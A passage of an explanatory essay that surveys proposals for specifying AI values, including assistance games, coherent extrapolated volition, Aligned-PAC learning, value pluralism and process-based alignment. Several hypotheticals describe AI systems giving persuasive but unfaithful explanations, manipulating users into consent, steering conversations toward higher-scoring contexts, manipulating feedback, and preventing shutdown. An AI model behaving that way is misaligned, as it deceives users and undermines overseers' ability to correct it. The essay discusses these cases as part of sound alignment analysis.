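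Yudkowsky answers that a system stops learning when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people can now state would leave the system far from human values at that point. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether the system can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

Russell's 99.9% refers to the effect on people, but a specification that looks nearly right may still have terrible effects. Carey's faulty robot, for example, differs from the correct one by a single sign. However, the objection applies mainly to systems that can learn what they need without people's cooperation and can prevent shutdown. A household robot that learns mostly by asking its owner gains little from disabling its switch.

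### Making assistance games practical

For years, assistance games could be solved only in tiny examples, because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Later studies still mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer.

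Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a separate search algorithm uses those predictions to plan.

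The method also needs a model of how people behave. This model combines planning with a network trained to imitate five people recorded in 18 building sessions. The simulated person needed about 245 building actions when working alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and 179 with AssistanceZero. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. If a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

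These results show that a system can be useful while still uncertain what someone wants. But every participant had a definite house to build, and the prior came from a collection of similar houses, so the experiment could not test what happens when the prior leaves out the real goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, training chatbots in the same way, with a simulated user pursuing a hidden task and a second model judging whether the chatbot completed it. They argue that a chatbot would then have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would know the task.

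### Coherent extrapolated volition

In an assistance game, the system aims to satisfy a person's preferences, but people may prefer something only because they are mistaken. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

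He extends this idea from facts to character, and from Fred to humanity. The target is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. Fred might want to kill Steve out of hatred, but wish to be free of hatred. If he would be horrified by the idea once he was free of it, killing Steve isn't part of his volition.

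The system acts only where these idealised wishes agree. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't a majority vote. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. Where the system can't predict humanity's future choices, it should keep options open and wait for people to choose. If it finds people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

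Programmers specify only the "initial dynamic", the procedure that works out what people would want. That procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people's idealised wishes require it, so it allows for much more change than an assistance game does. But the first version sets the criteria for knowing more or being a better person, and any later change depends on those criteria. An error in them could also distort the judgement about whether to correct it. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the main problems are that the procedure would be extremely difficult to implement and that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

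### Aligned-PAC learning

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) replace the single hidden target with a large family of requirements. They start from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a theory of how many examples a system needs before its success on them is likely to carry over to new ones. Ordinary PAC learning takes the scoring rule as given, while Aligned-PAC learning is about whether success under some scoring rules will carry over to others the system has not seen.

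Each requirement, or proxy, consists of a loss ℓ (a score for which lower is better), a source D of situations, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. A distribution T says how likely each proxy is to come up. The aim is to find a policy h with the lowest probability of failing a proxy drawn from T:

P(average loss of h on D > τ)

The threshold prevents good results on one requirement from making up for failure on another. Suppose a self-driving car learns by imitating human drivers. A new version lowers the loss by 0.01 in ordinary scenes but raises it by 10 in dangerous ones, which make up one scene in 10,000. The average loss falls by about 0.009, so the new version looks better. If a separate proxy measures performance in dangerous scenes, the new version fails that requirement however well it drives in ordinary ones.

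Testing a finished system is the easier part of the problem. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a tester wants to detect any system that misses its threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements. Under the paper's formula, the tester needs 120 newly drawn proxies with 35 new situations each, or 4,200 situations in all. A system that bad has at most a 5% chance of passing every proxy. The guarantee holds only if the developers settle on the system before the test. If they use the results to improve it, they need new proxies for the next test.

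No one yet knows, in general, how many proxies a system must be trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a simple case in which developers choose from a finite list of systems and can measure every average loss exactly. If the list has 1,000 systems, standard probability bounds show that about 2,120 proxies are enough for 95% confidence that every system's failure rate on those proxies is within five percentage points of its true rate. Such bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large neural networks.

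The researchers also describe a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements the system is failing. The system then chooses at random among the resulting models each time it runs. They prove that this mixture satisfies every training proxy on average, assuming that a single policy can satisfy almost all the requirements by a margin and that the training algorithm finds a nearly optimal model for every weighting. The proof doesn't cover requirements outside the training set.

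All these guarantees also depend on T representing what people want. A thousand nearly identical proxies may all omit something important, and a requirement that T never generates can't appear in training or testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, but warn that the agent might share the blind spots of the system it is meant to test.

### What stays fixed

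| Proposal | What the system learns | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Which θ describes the person | θ itself, the prior, and the assumed link between behaviour and θ |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want under idealised conditions | The initial dynamic, unless the wishes it works out call for a change |
| Aligned-PAC learning | A policy that meets many requirements | The distribution T, with its losses and thresholds |

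Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward parameters "static". A static θ can still describe preferences that vary with the time of day. But if a person gives up coffee after a year with the robot, the robot has to treat this as evidence about what θ was all along. The model cannot represent a real change of mind, including one that the robot caused. Some critics also deny that people have a utility function for the robot to discover.

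## The case that no fixed objective can hold human values

Some critics, including Spizzirri, deny that people have a utility function for a machine to discover. In *The Specification Trap*, he bases his case on three older philosophical problems. Facts about what people choose do not settle what ought to be done. Human values are plural, and some have no common measure. A fixed encoding of values will misfit the situations the system itself creates. Researchers have partial remedies for each problem, but Spizzirri argues that they undermine one another as long as the specification stays closed.

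Spizzirri's claim is about robust alignment, which means that a system keeps the same underlying commitments when it gains new abilities, meets situations its training did not cover, or acquires tools and resources. The strength of the claim has varied. In the first version, *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment* (2025), he wrote only that specifying values "appears structurally unstable". By February 2026 he held that methods that specify values cannot produce robust alignment by themselves. In the April 2026 revision he blames closure, not specification as such, and calls his prediction "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty".

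### From what people choose to what ought to be done

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. Training data record facts, such as which of two answers someone preferred. Spizzirri points out that this person may have acted on a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform, a misunderstanding, or a plan to influence the model's later answers, any of which would produce the same record.

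Part of this problem is factual, since it concerns what the person wanted. Developers can ask people for their reasons, or repeat the question a week later. But they also have to assume something about how wants lead to choices. A common assumption is that the probability of a choice c rises with its expected utility U(c):

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a reader chooses between a news post with a utility of 2 and a quarrel with a utility of 1. With β = 1, the reader picks the news 73% of the time. A second reader has utilities of −2 and −1 for the same options and a β of −1, and so tends to pick the option they like less. The product βU is the same for both readers, so they behave identically and no observer could tell them apart by their choices.

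*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out such perverse ones. The paper suggests assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A system would then treat a choice made after long thought as better evidence than a hasty one.

Hume's own problem remains even when the facts are clear. Großmann mentions a method for removing bias from language data. It deletes the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female". The data contain both associations, so a person has to judge which one is a harmful stereotype.

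But people can make that judgement openly. Suppose designers start from the premise that a system should give adults what they would choose if well informed, unless this harms someone else. Together with facts about informed choices and harms, the premise implies what the system should do. Spizzirri objects that such premises often enter as modelling choices, as when an assistance game assumes that the person has a utility function. That is a good reason to state the premise, so that others can dispute it. Hume's gap means that no one can derive values from data alone, but a fixed objective does not require this. The gap is not a reason to prefer a continuing process either, because a record of a conversation is also factual. Spizzirri accepts that no method closes the gap, but he hopes that continuing contact with people will keep an early mistake from becoming permanent.

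### What a preference leaves out

Preferences may be the wrong basis for representing human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because it conveys only that one option ranks above another. Honesty, health and beauty are "thick" concepts, which describe a thing as well as commend it. If someone prefers a short, honest answer to a long, evasive one, the preference doesn't show whether honesty or brevity mattered to them. A system that has learned only the preference cannot predict which answer the person will want when the honest one is longer.

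Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a human decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as they can, and then decides. The weighing may leave some options unranked. In this model, people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a system needs to learn about those values and reasons as well as the preferences.

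The critique's proponents accept that a reward function can be adequate for some tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do maths homework, they usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a reward function can represent those trade-offs as long as the system optimising it stays within the task. The proponents' doubts concern an assistant that serves someone in many settings over a long time, during which the person's preferences will change. Some of that change comes from learning, and the assistant could aim at what the person would want with better information. But people also take up new ways of life, or adapt to hardship by wanting less. In those cases their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones, so better information doesn't settle which the assistant should serve.

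### Values with no common measure

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy cannot be ranked on a single scale, and that some conflicts between them cannot be resolved without real loss. Spizzirri concludes that no utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability, the lack of a common unit, from incomparability. No common unit measures what an apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a person's life, but the achievement clearly contributes more. A utility function can record that ranking by giving the achievement a higher number. Spizzirri's inference therefore needs the stronger claim that some options have no complete ranking.

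Chang supports the stronger claim with the same kind of test as the bruised apple and the orange. In this case, a patient must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, and judges neither less painful overall. If the patient reasonably still judges neither less painful when the headache is a day shorter, the original options were not equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. Some philosophers attribute these cases to ignorance or vagueness. Chang replies that the patient is the authority on which hurts more, so missing information cannot explain every case.

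If some options are on a par, no single utility function can represent them, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A set of utility functions can represent them. Suppose a moderation system scores each action for free expression and for safety, and the platform accepts any weight w from 0.4 to 0.6 for expression, with the rest going to safety.

| Action | Expression | Safety | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.6 |
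|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Leave it up and allow replies | 11 | 2 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Remove the post | 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Hide it from most readers | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

One action is better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Leaving the post up and removing it are both better than hiding it, but neither is better than the other. Allowing replies is better than simply leaving the post up but still not better than removing it, just as the shorter headache was not better than the week of severe pain. This set of functions is as formal and fixed as a single function. Pluralism therefore rules out a complete representation by one number, but not every formal representation, as Spizzirri claimed in February 2026.

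The system still has to do something with the post. Spizzirri lists three ways to choose among unranked options: apply a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which is too slow for a system that makes many decisions. A defender can answer that choosing an option doesn't imply that it is better, and that people also have to choose among options they can't rank.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang allows the system to choose at random between options that cannot be compared, but not between options on a par. In a talk summarised in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argued that people can make an option more valuable by committing to it. For example, someone who commits to a partner makes that partner the best person for them to spend their life with, and such commitments shape the values they go on to hold.

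If Chang is right, pluralism provides a better argument for a continuing process than the one Spizzirri draws from Berlin. When two options are on a par, a system cannot discover in advance how a person ranks them, because there is no ranking until the person commits. A fixed rule could still require the system to ask in such cases. Chang proposes machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a human. She leads a publicly funded project to develop a framework for this, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

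Recognising these choices may be the harder part. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation cannot identify incommensurability, and that calling in a human is not enough in many settings. Such methods commonly look for options that no alternative beats on every objective. Options on a par meet this condition, but so does an action that gains a little safety by suppressing almost all expression. The weights in the moderation example separate these cases only because someone chose the range. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) are more optimistic and think algorithms can compare unlike goods if there is a covering value, a respect in which both count as better or worse, and if "on a par" is a permitted result.

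### An impossibility theorem

Peter Eckersley's argument starts from moral convictions that contradict one another. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about what makes one population better than another. The simplest uses four conditions, which all assume that other things are equal:

- Quality: there is some perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
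- Dominance addition: raising the welfare of everyone who exists and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any well-off group there is a larger, worse-off group such that giving everyone in both groups the same welfare, at any chosen level between the two, is at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

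Suppose a welfare level of 100 is very high, levels of 1, 2 and 3 are all very low, and a million people at 100 satisfy the quality condition. We can then change the population in three steps.

| Population | Total welfare | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | |
| 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | Not worse, by dominance addition |
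| 100 million at 2 | 200 million | At least as good, by inequality aversion, if 99 million is a large enough group |
| 100 million at 3 | 300 million | Better, by egalitarian dominance |

The last population must be better than the first. But the quality condition makes the first at least as good as the last, so no ranking satisfies all four conditions. An objective that maximises total welfare violates the quality condition, and one that maximises average welfare violates dominance addition because the first step lowers the average from 100 to 2.

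Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid this problem. A learned model that ranks all outcomes still breaks at least one of the conditions, even though the people who supply comparisons may endorse every step of the circle. Eckersley would therefore leave some comparisons open. At least two must be open, because the other three would settle a single open one by transitivity. A system could also assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of n conditions, at least one of the probabilities must be 1/n or more.

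The theorem proves an impossibility only for those who accept all four conditions. Some philosophers reject the quality condition and accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such an answer into high-stakes systems while people disagree about it, such as systems that allocate medical resources and must trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility. A system that selects posts for a feed, by contrast, rarely has to compare populations of different sizes. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts will arise among freedom, knowledge and fairness.

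The theorem also does not favour a process over a fixed objective. A citizens' panel that ranked these populations completely and consistently would break one of the theorem's conditions too. Designers could set the uncertain objectives that Eckersley recommends at the start and never change them. His result is a reason to build uncertainty into a system's objective, whether or not that objective ever changes.

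### When a system changes what its instructions mean

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the problem of how a reasoning program can work out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett broadened it into the problem of telling which features of the world are relevant to a task. Spizzirri extends it to values, arguing that designers encode values for the world they know and the system's operation then changes that world.

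His first example is transparency. Developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system then becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean either clear explanation or faithful explanation, and the original encoding does not distinguish them. More ratings will not help if raters cannot detect the difference.

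The second example is consent. Developers train an assistant to get a user's explicit approval before it does anything important. The assistant builds emotional rapport with its users, since trusting users are easier to assist, and they start approving things they would once have refused. The assistant has their approval, but it may have undermined their ability to choose freely.

Spizzirri distinguishes these cases from distributional shift, in which a system encounters a different mix of situations than it was trained on. Developers can correct distributional shift by retraining on new data, but he thinks retraining cannot correct a change in the concepts themselves, because people express their new preferences in the old vocabulary.

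But the concepts in his examples may not have changed. People who asked for an explanation presumably always wanted a true one, and clarity was a proxy that stopped working. Courts set aside contracts obtained by undue influence long before anyone built an AI assistant. If so, the designers captured too little of an old concept, which is a serious error but perhaps an avoidable one. Großmann describes a case in which only the facts change. An AI system helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, and later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. The same help could now be dangerous. A fixed objective that penalised harm could still give the right answer if the system learned about the pathogen.

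Both of Spizzirri's examples are also problems for a system that continually revises its values. If raters cannot spot an unfaithful explanation, the system's everyday users probably can't either. Users who trust an assistant too much are in a poor position to correct it. Someone has to discover the problem in another way, for instance by examining the model's internal workings. Developers could then include the new distinction in the next fixed specification, although the system may have done harm in the meantime.

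The examples illustrate a difficulty that depends on how much a system changes its surroundings, but they do not prove Spizzirri's general claim that any static encoding will fit the future poorly. A chatbot that writes for millions of people may change what they consider honest authorship, whereas a chess program doesn't change what counts as checkmate.

### Whether the remedies undermine one another

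Spizzirri's distinctive claim is that the three problems are worse together, because each remedy works only if the designers have already solved another of the problems. Designers might try to get around Hume's gap by gathering enough data about choices that it converges on stable values, but if values are plural and conflict, there may be nothing for it to converge on. They might handle plural values by weighting several objectives, but they would need grounds for the weights, which facts about choices cannot supply. And the system's own effects would put any fixed solution out of date.

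The circle arises only if the designers must derive the weights from data. If they supply a normative premise themselves, it can include the weights. The platform in the moderation example could publish its range of 0.4 to 0.6, give its reasons, and let a panel of users settle the cases that remain open. Its premise might be mistaken or unpopular, but the platform could adopt it without first solving the other two problems. It would still have to revise the premise as the world changed. Spizzirri leaves open whether a closed method that nobody has yet thought of could avoid all three problems, but his argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes one.

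Another possible solution is to specify meta-preferences, or preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values. For example, a platform's users might want safety to prevail whenever a post threatens a named person. Spizzirri answers that meta-preferences are values too and can conflict in the same way, so the regress either never ends or ends in an arbitrary choice. But a stopping point that people agree on need not be arbitrary. People who disagree about policy often accept the result of an election because they regard the procedure as fair. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that values are plural and would align AI with principles that come from a fair process. Großmann finds their proposal more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but notes that someone must then define a fair process. That is difficult, but the regress argument does not show that it is impossible.

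Moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, have a different reply. The LessWrong essay *Alignment to What* suggests that a system should try to find out what makes humans flourish, as one investigates other facts, instead of following a ranked list of values. People who disagree about the ranking would then be disagreeing about something with a correct answer. Spizzirri objects that realists disagree about what the moral facts are, and that nobody knows how to tell whether a system has found them.

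Evolutionary debunking arguments, which challenge human values on the basis of their evolutionary origins, make the second objection more pressing. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024) examines their bearing on AI. If natural selection favoured certain moral judgements because they helped our ancestors survive, those judgements may be poor evidence of moral facts, and so may training data based on them. Still, Spizzirri concedes that realism would turn alignment into a problem of estimation, and such a problem can be very hard without being impossible.

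### Three levels of updating

Every working system, even one that revises its own values, needs some kind of specification, so Spizzirri came to blame closure rather than specification itself. In February 2026 he dismissed continual updating as a "moving trap", but he now calls it the right direction and says that current versions do not go far enough.

| Level | What changes | What the system optimises |
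|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-closure | Developers replace the specification from time to time | A fixed target between replacements |
| Continuous parameter updating | The model's weights change during use | A fixed target throughout |
| Constitutive developmental coupling | Interaction with people forms and revises the values, including the concepts behind them | No fixed target |

Retraining a chatbot on new comparisons belongs to the first level, however often developers do it. Monolith, the recommendation system that learns from clicks as they arrive, belongs to the second. A chatbot can also adapt to what a user tells it during a conversation. Spizzirri places this at the first level, because the adaptation disappears when the conversation ends and the weights don't change.

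At the second level, a system uses its interaction with people as data for updating its representation of values. At the third, interaction helps make the values what they are, much as commitment does in Chang's account of hard choices. Spizzirri lists four requirements for the third level. The system must deal continually with people who respond to it morally, face real consequences of its actions, take part in moral discussion that can change its participants' minds, and be able to revise its own concepts. It would still have to act when values conflict, but it could resolve each conflict in context and reconsider its decision later.

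No existing system works this way, and Spizzirri says the strongest objection to his paper is that "open specification" is a placeholder for a solution. He grants that the objection has force and leaves the answer to later papers. He says a closed system would refute him if it stayed robustly aligned as its abilities and autonomy grew and its circumstances changed. That test may be hard to complete, because although a closed system that had behaved well so far would count against his prediction, he could still expect it to fail at the next increase in capability.

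## Alignment as a continuing process

Spizzirri's open specification is the most ambitious replacement for a fixed objective, but it is still mostly a sketch. Other writers more modestly propose that people and institutions keep completing and renegotiating the rules, and that systems be able to follow the rules as they change. These proposals differ in how they handle unforeseen requests.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to keep notes for the doctors and arrange care. By rule, it must follow each patient's instructions about their own care. A patient in the early stages of dementia asks it to record that she never wants to move to a nursing home, and to follow this instruction even if she later asks to go. If the assistant agrees, it may later have two opposite instructions from her. The rule doesn't specify which one to follow, because whoever wrote it assumed that a patient has one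 set of wishes at a time.

### Filling the gaps in a contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares specifying an objective to writing a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify the parties' obligations in every situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and drafting terms for remote possibilities costs more than it is worth. They work anyway, because culture and law supply implied terms. A painter hired to paint a kitchen doesn't paint over the light switches, even if the contract never mentions them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to study how people connect a short agreement with the norms around it, and to build AI that can do the same.

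The clinic's assistant can draw on many outside norms. Many countries let people record their wishes about future care or appoint someone to decide for them, usually with conditions such as having witnesses. A human receptionist who had never read those laws would still know that receptionists have no authority to hold a patient to such a promise. An assistant with the same understanding would write down the wish and the date, explain that its note isn't binding, and suggest that the patient ask her doctor about a formal document. The clinic wouldn't have to rewrite the rules first. If the law changed the following year, the assistant's duties would change too, provided it read "the law" de dicto, as whatever the law is at the time.

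This proposal is compatible with a fixed objective, which could be to maximise a score within the norms that people would take as implied. It works less well when the outside norms also have gaps. For example, there is no settled custom for how much weight a doctor should give to the report of an assistant that has talked with a patient every day for three years. People who disagree about a contract can also have a court settle it afterwards, but an assistant has to predict the answer, and it may repeat a wrong prediction in thousands of conversations before anyone complains.

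### Principles from a fair process

In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on an account he developed with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argues that AI should be aligned with principles produced by a fair process. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the talk, he argues that more familiar targets, such as following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance to systems that work in many domains and deal with several parties. He also argues that these targets neglect the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects, who may disagree about what is valuable.

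The patient's request affects her daughter, who may have to care for her at home, and the nurses who visit. A rule to follow the patient's intentions doesn't take the daughter or the nurses into account, and a rule to be harmless doesn't settle whose harm matters more. Suppose a panel of patients, relatives and staff agrees that the assistant must pass every recorded wish to the doctor, together with any later wish that contradicts it, and must never argue a patient out of a present request. The daughter might have preferred a different rule, but she could accept this one if the panel had taken her objections seriously. The assistant would then act wrongly if it hid the later wish, even though the patient had asked it to.

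Gabriel also claims that his account identifies neglected ways a system can stop being aligned. One possible case is a system transferred from the clinic to a prison hospital. It behaves just as before but now affects people to whom nobody has justified its principles.

Even if people can define a fair process, it doesn't have to continue. A panel could meet once, and its principles could stand for 50 years. The argument for meeting again depends on the further claim that the people affected or their reasons will change.

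### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate norms for each of AI's social functions. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant would avoid harmful language. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want AI systems to adapt as those norms evolve.

The alternative they reject is a system that maximises everyone's preferences together. John Harsanyi provided the classic argument for it in 1955. Suppose that every person and the system satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that everyone agrees about the probabilities, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

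U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

He also argued for giving everyone the same weight. Suppose that 1,000 readers would each gain 1 from a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, and that ten authors would each lose 50. The readers would gain 1,000 in total and the authors would lose 500, so under equal weighting the chatbot should reproduce the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the authors might instead have a veto. Similarly, when deciding whether language is harmful, developers might give priority to the judgments of the people it would harm most, who often know more about its effects.

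Their objections to the weighted sum are partly practical. No system could compute the best outcome for all of humanity, and no company with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. People can also agree on a few constraints far more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Drivers who agree about little else still keep to the same side of the road. But constraints are easier to agree on partly because they settle less. Drivers still choose their own destinations under that rule, whereas the clinic needs to know what the assistant should do with two contradictory wishes.

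Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant be aligned with the norms of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It allows the person's values to change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so if a user wants to hurt someone out of anger, it might try to dissuade the user and might refuse to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that training from human feedback already works roughly this way, because the people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than whether they would personally like to read it.

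Under these norms, the assistant shouldn't decide for itself that a nursing home is best for the dementia patient and then talk her into it. But if she later asks to move, her request might express a change in her values, which a good assistant would respect, or it might be a symptom of her illness. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't determine which it is, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide such matters collectively.

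When people fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let a system follow the norms that people would have agreed to if they had negotiated, which also takes less time and effort than real negotiation. Where a system has little effect on others, each party can use its own system. Cases where a system seriously harms outsiders are harder, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties will at least agree on minimum safety standards. Separate assistants for the patient and her daughter wouldn't solve the clinic's problem, because both assistants would have to deal with the same move.

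### Roles and the reward for changing them

A designer might try to build role norms into an ordinary reward function by giving it a different scoring rule for each role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why this can go wrong. If c is the current role or context and s is the state of the world, a system that cares about its total score maximises

R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + …

An AI assistant can raise its total score across contexts by doing each job better, but also by spending more time in the contexts where it scores highest. Suppose an assistant for patients gets 1 point for a conversation about appointments, where it nearly always succeeds, and 0.6 for one about future care. Five conversations of each kind give it 8 points, while ten about appointments give it 10. The assistant would therefore score higher by steering a patient who came to discuss future care toward appointments instead.

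Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a remedy, adapted from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown, that deliberately gives the assistant incomplete preferences. The assistant ranks two courses of events only if they contain the same contexts in the same order. It can compare better and worse ways of handling five conversations of each sort, but it has no preference between that schedule and ten conversations about appointments. They say it is still unclear how to build such preferences into large systems, but that doing so may be unnecessary for tools with a narrow task and a time limit, which gain nothing from changing their surroundings.

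The same problem arises for any process that revises rules. A system that adds up its score across successive versions of its rules has a reason to favour the version that is easiest to satisfy.

### Appropriate conduct without agreement

The proposals so far rely on people reaching some agreement, or on norms that already exist. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) expect deep disagreement to last. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, although they write in a personal capacity. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would reach the same ethics if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. They think that societies hold together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise manage conflict, and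 that many people follow rules they dislike because they accept the procedure, fear punishment or find obeying convenient.

They count coherent extrapolated volition among the proposals that rest on this axiom, because it treats present disagreements as errors that ideal reflection would remove. As evidence against convergence, they cite disagreements that persist despite more education, information and time to think. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that nobody has observed people under conditions close to the ideal ones he describes. His system also acts only where people's idealised wishes agree, so it needs less convergence than the critics suggest.

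Leibo and colleagues would judge a system by whether its conduct is appropriate, which means that it fits the norms of the setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedy writers, but not from one that provides technical support. A system that cannot tell where it is has to be bland enough for the least forgiving setting, however capable it is. They therefore prefer many specialised systems to one that behaves in the same way everywhere, and they give four design principles:

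- Contextual grounding: the system has access to information about its surroundings, such as the region, people's social roles and local practices.
- Community customization: communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: the system keeps learning what is appropriate from people's approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have authority over part of the system's conduct.

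Under these principles, the assistant might treat the patient's request differently in two towns, depending on how families there usually make such decisions. It would also learn from complaints, and this is where the proposal is weakest. Leibo and colleagues themselves argue that people often can't tell an important rule from a silly one, since a community may punish violations of both in the same way. A system that learns from disapproval will have the same trouble. If nurses complain whenever a patient's recorded wish delays a transfer, and the patients protected by such wishes can no longer complain, the assistant may learn to stop mentioning them.

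Overlapping authorities are part of the answer, because a regulator or a patients' association could object to what the ward finds convenient. Leibo and colleagues mention the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States as a case where people obeyed a law they disliked. A wider authority also overrode local norms in that case, and the clinic's patients might need one to do the same.

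A powerful system might also manipulate the feedback it learns from. Leibo and colleagues reply that designers should build decentralised feedback mechanisms that become stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, rather than go back to searching for the one true objective function. This is a demanding requirement. Many sources of feedback help if a system can influence only some of them, but they help much less if the same assistant talks to the patient, her daughter and the regulator.

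### What AI companies do now

Anthropic's 2026 constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company's models should behave. Both say they will be revised, and both contain fixed limits. These commitments are compatible because a limit can be fixed for the model and everyone who talks to it while the company can still change that limit in a later version.

Such limits are useful because, if a model could revise every rule in response to a good argument, anyone with a persuasive bad argument could change its conduct. However, the model will also apply a limit in rare, unforeseen cases where it does harm, and a company can correct this only after such a case has come to light.

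Under this practice, unlike the proposals above, the company decides on revisions to the rules and makes them at intervals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see training on written principles, including principles collected from the public, as a step towards aligning assistants with norms instead of preferences. Spizzirri would classify the practice as periodic re-closure. He allows that frequent replacement can keep the gap between the written values and current ones tolerable, but expects a sufficiently capable system to exploit the gap faster than its developers can close it. A clinic that uses such a model first faces a more practical problem, because someone has to notice that the rules don't cover the patient's request. Then either the clinic has to add an instruction or the company has to amend its document.

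### When the system's own aims develop

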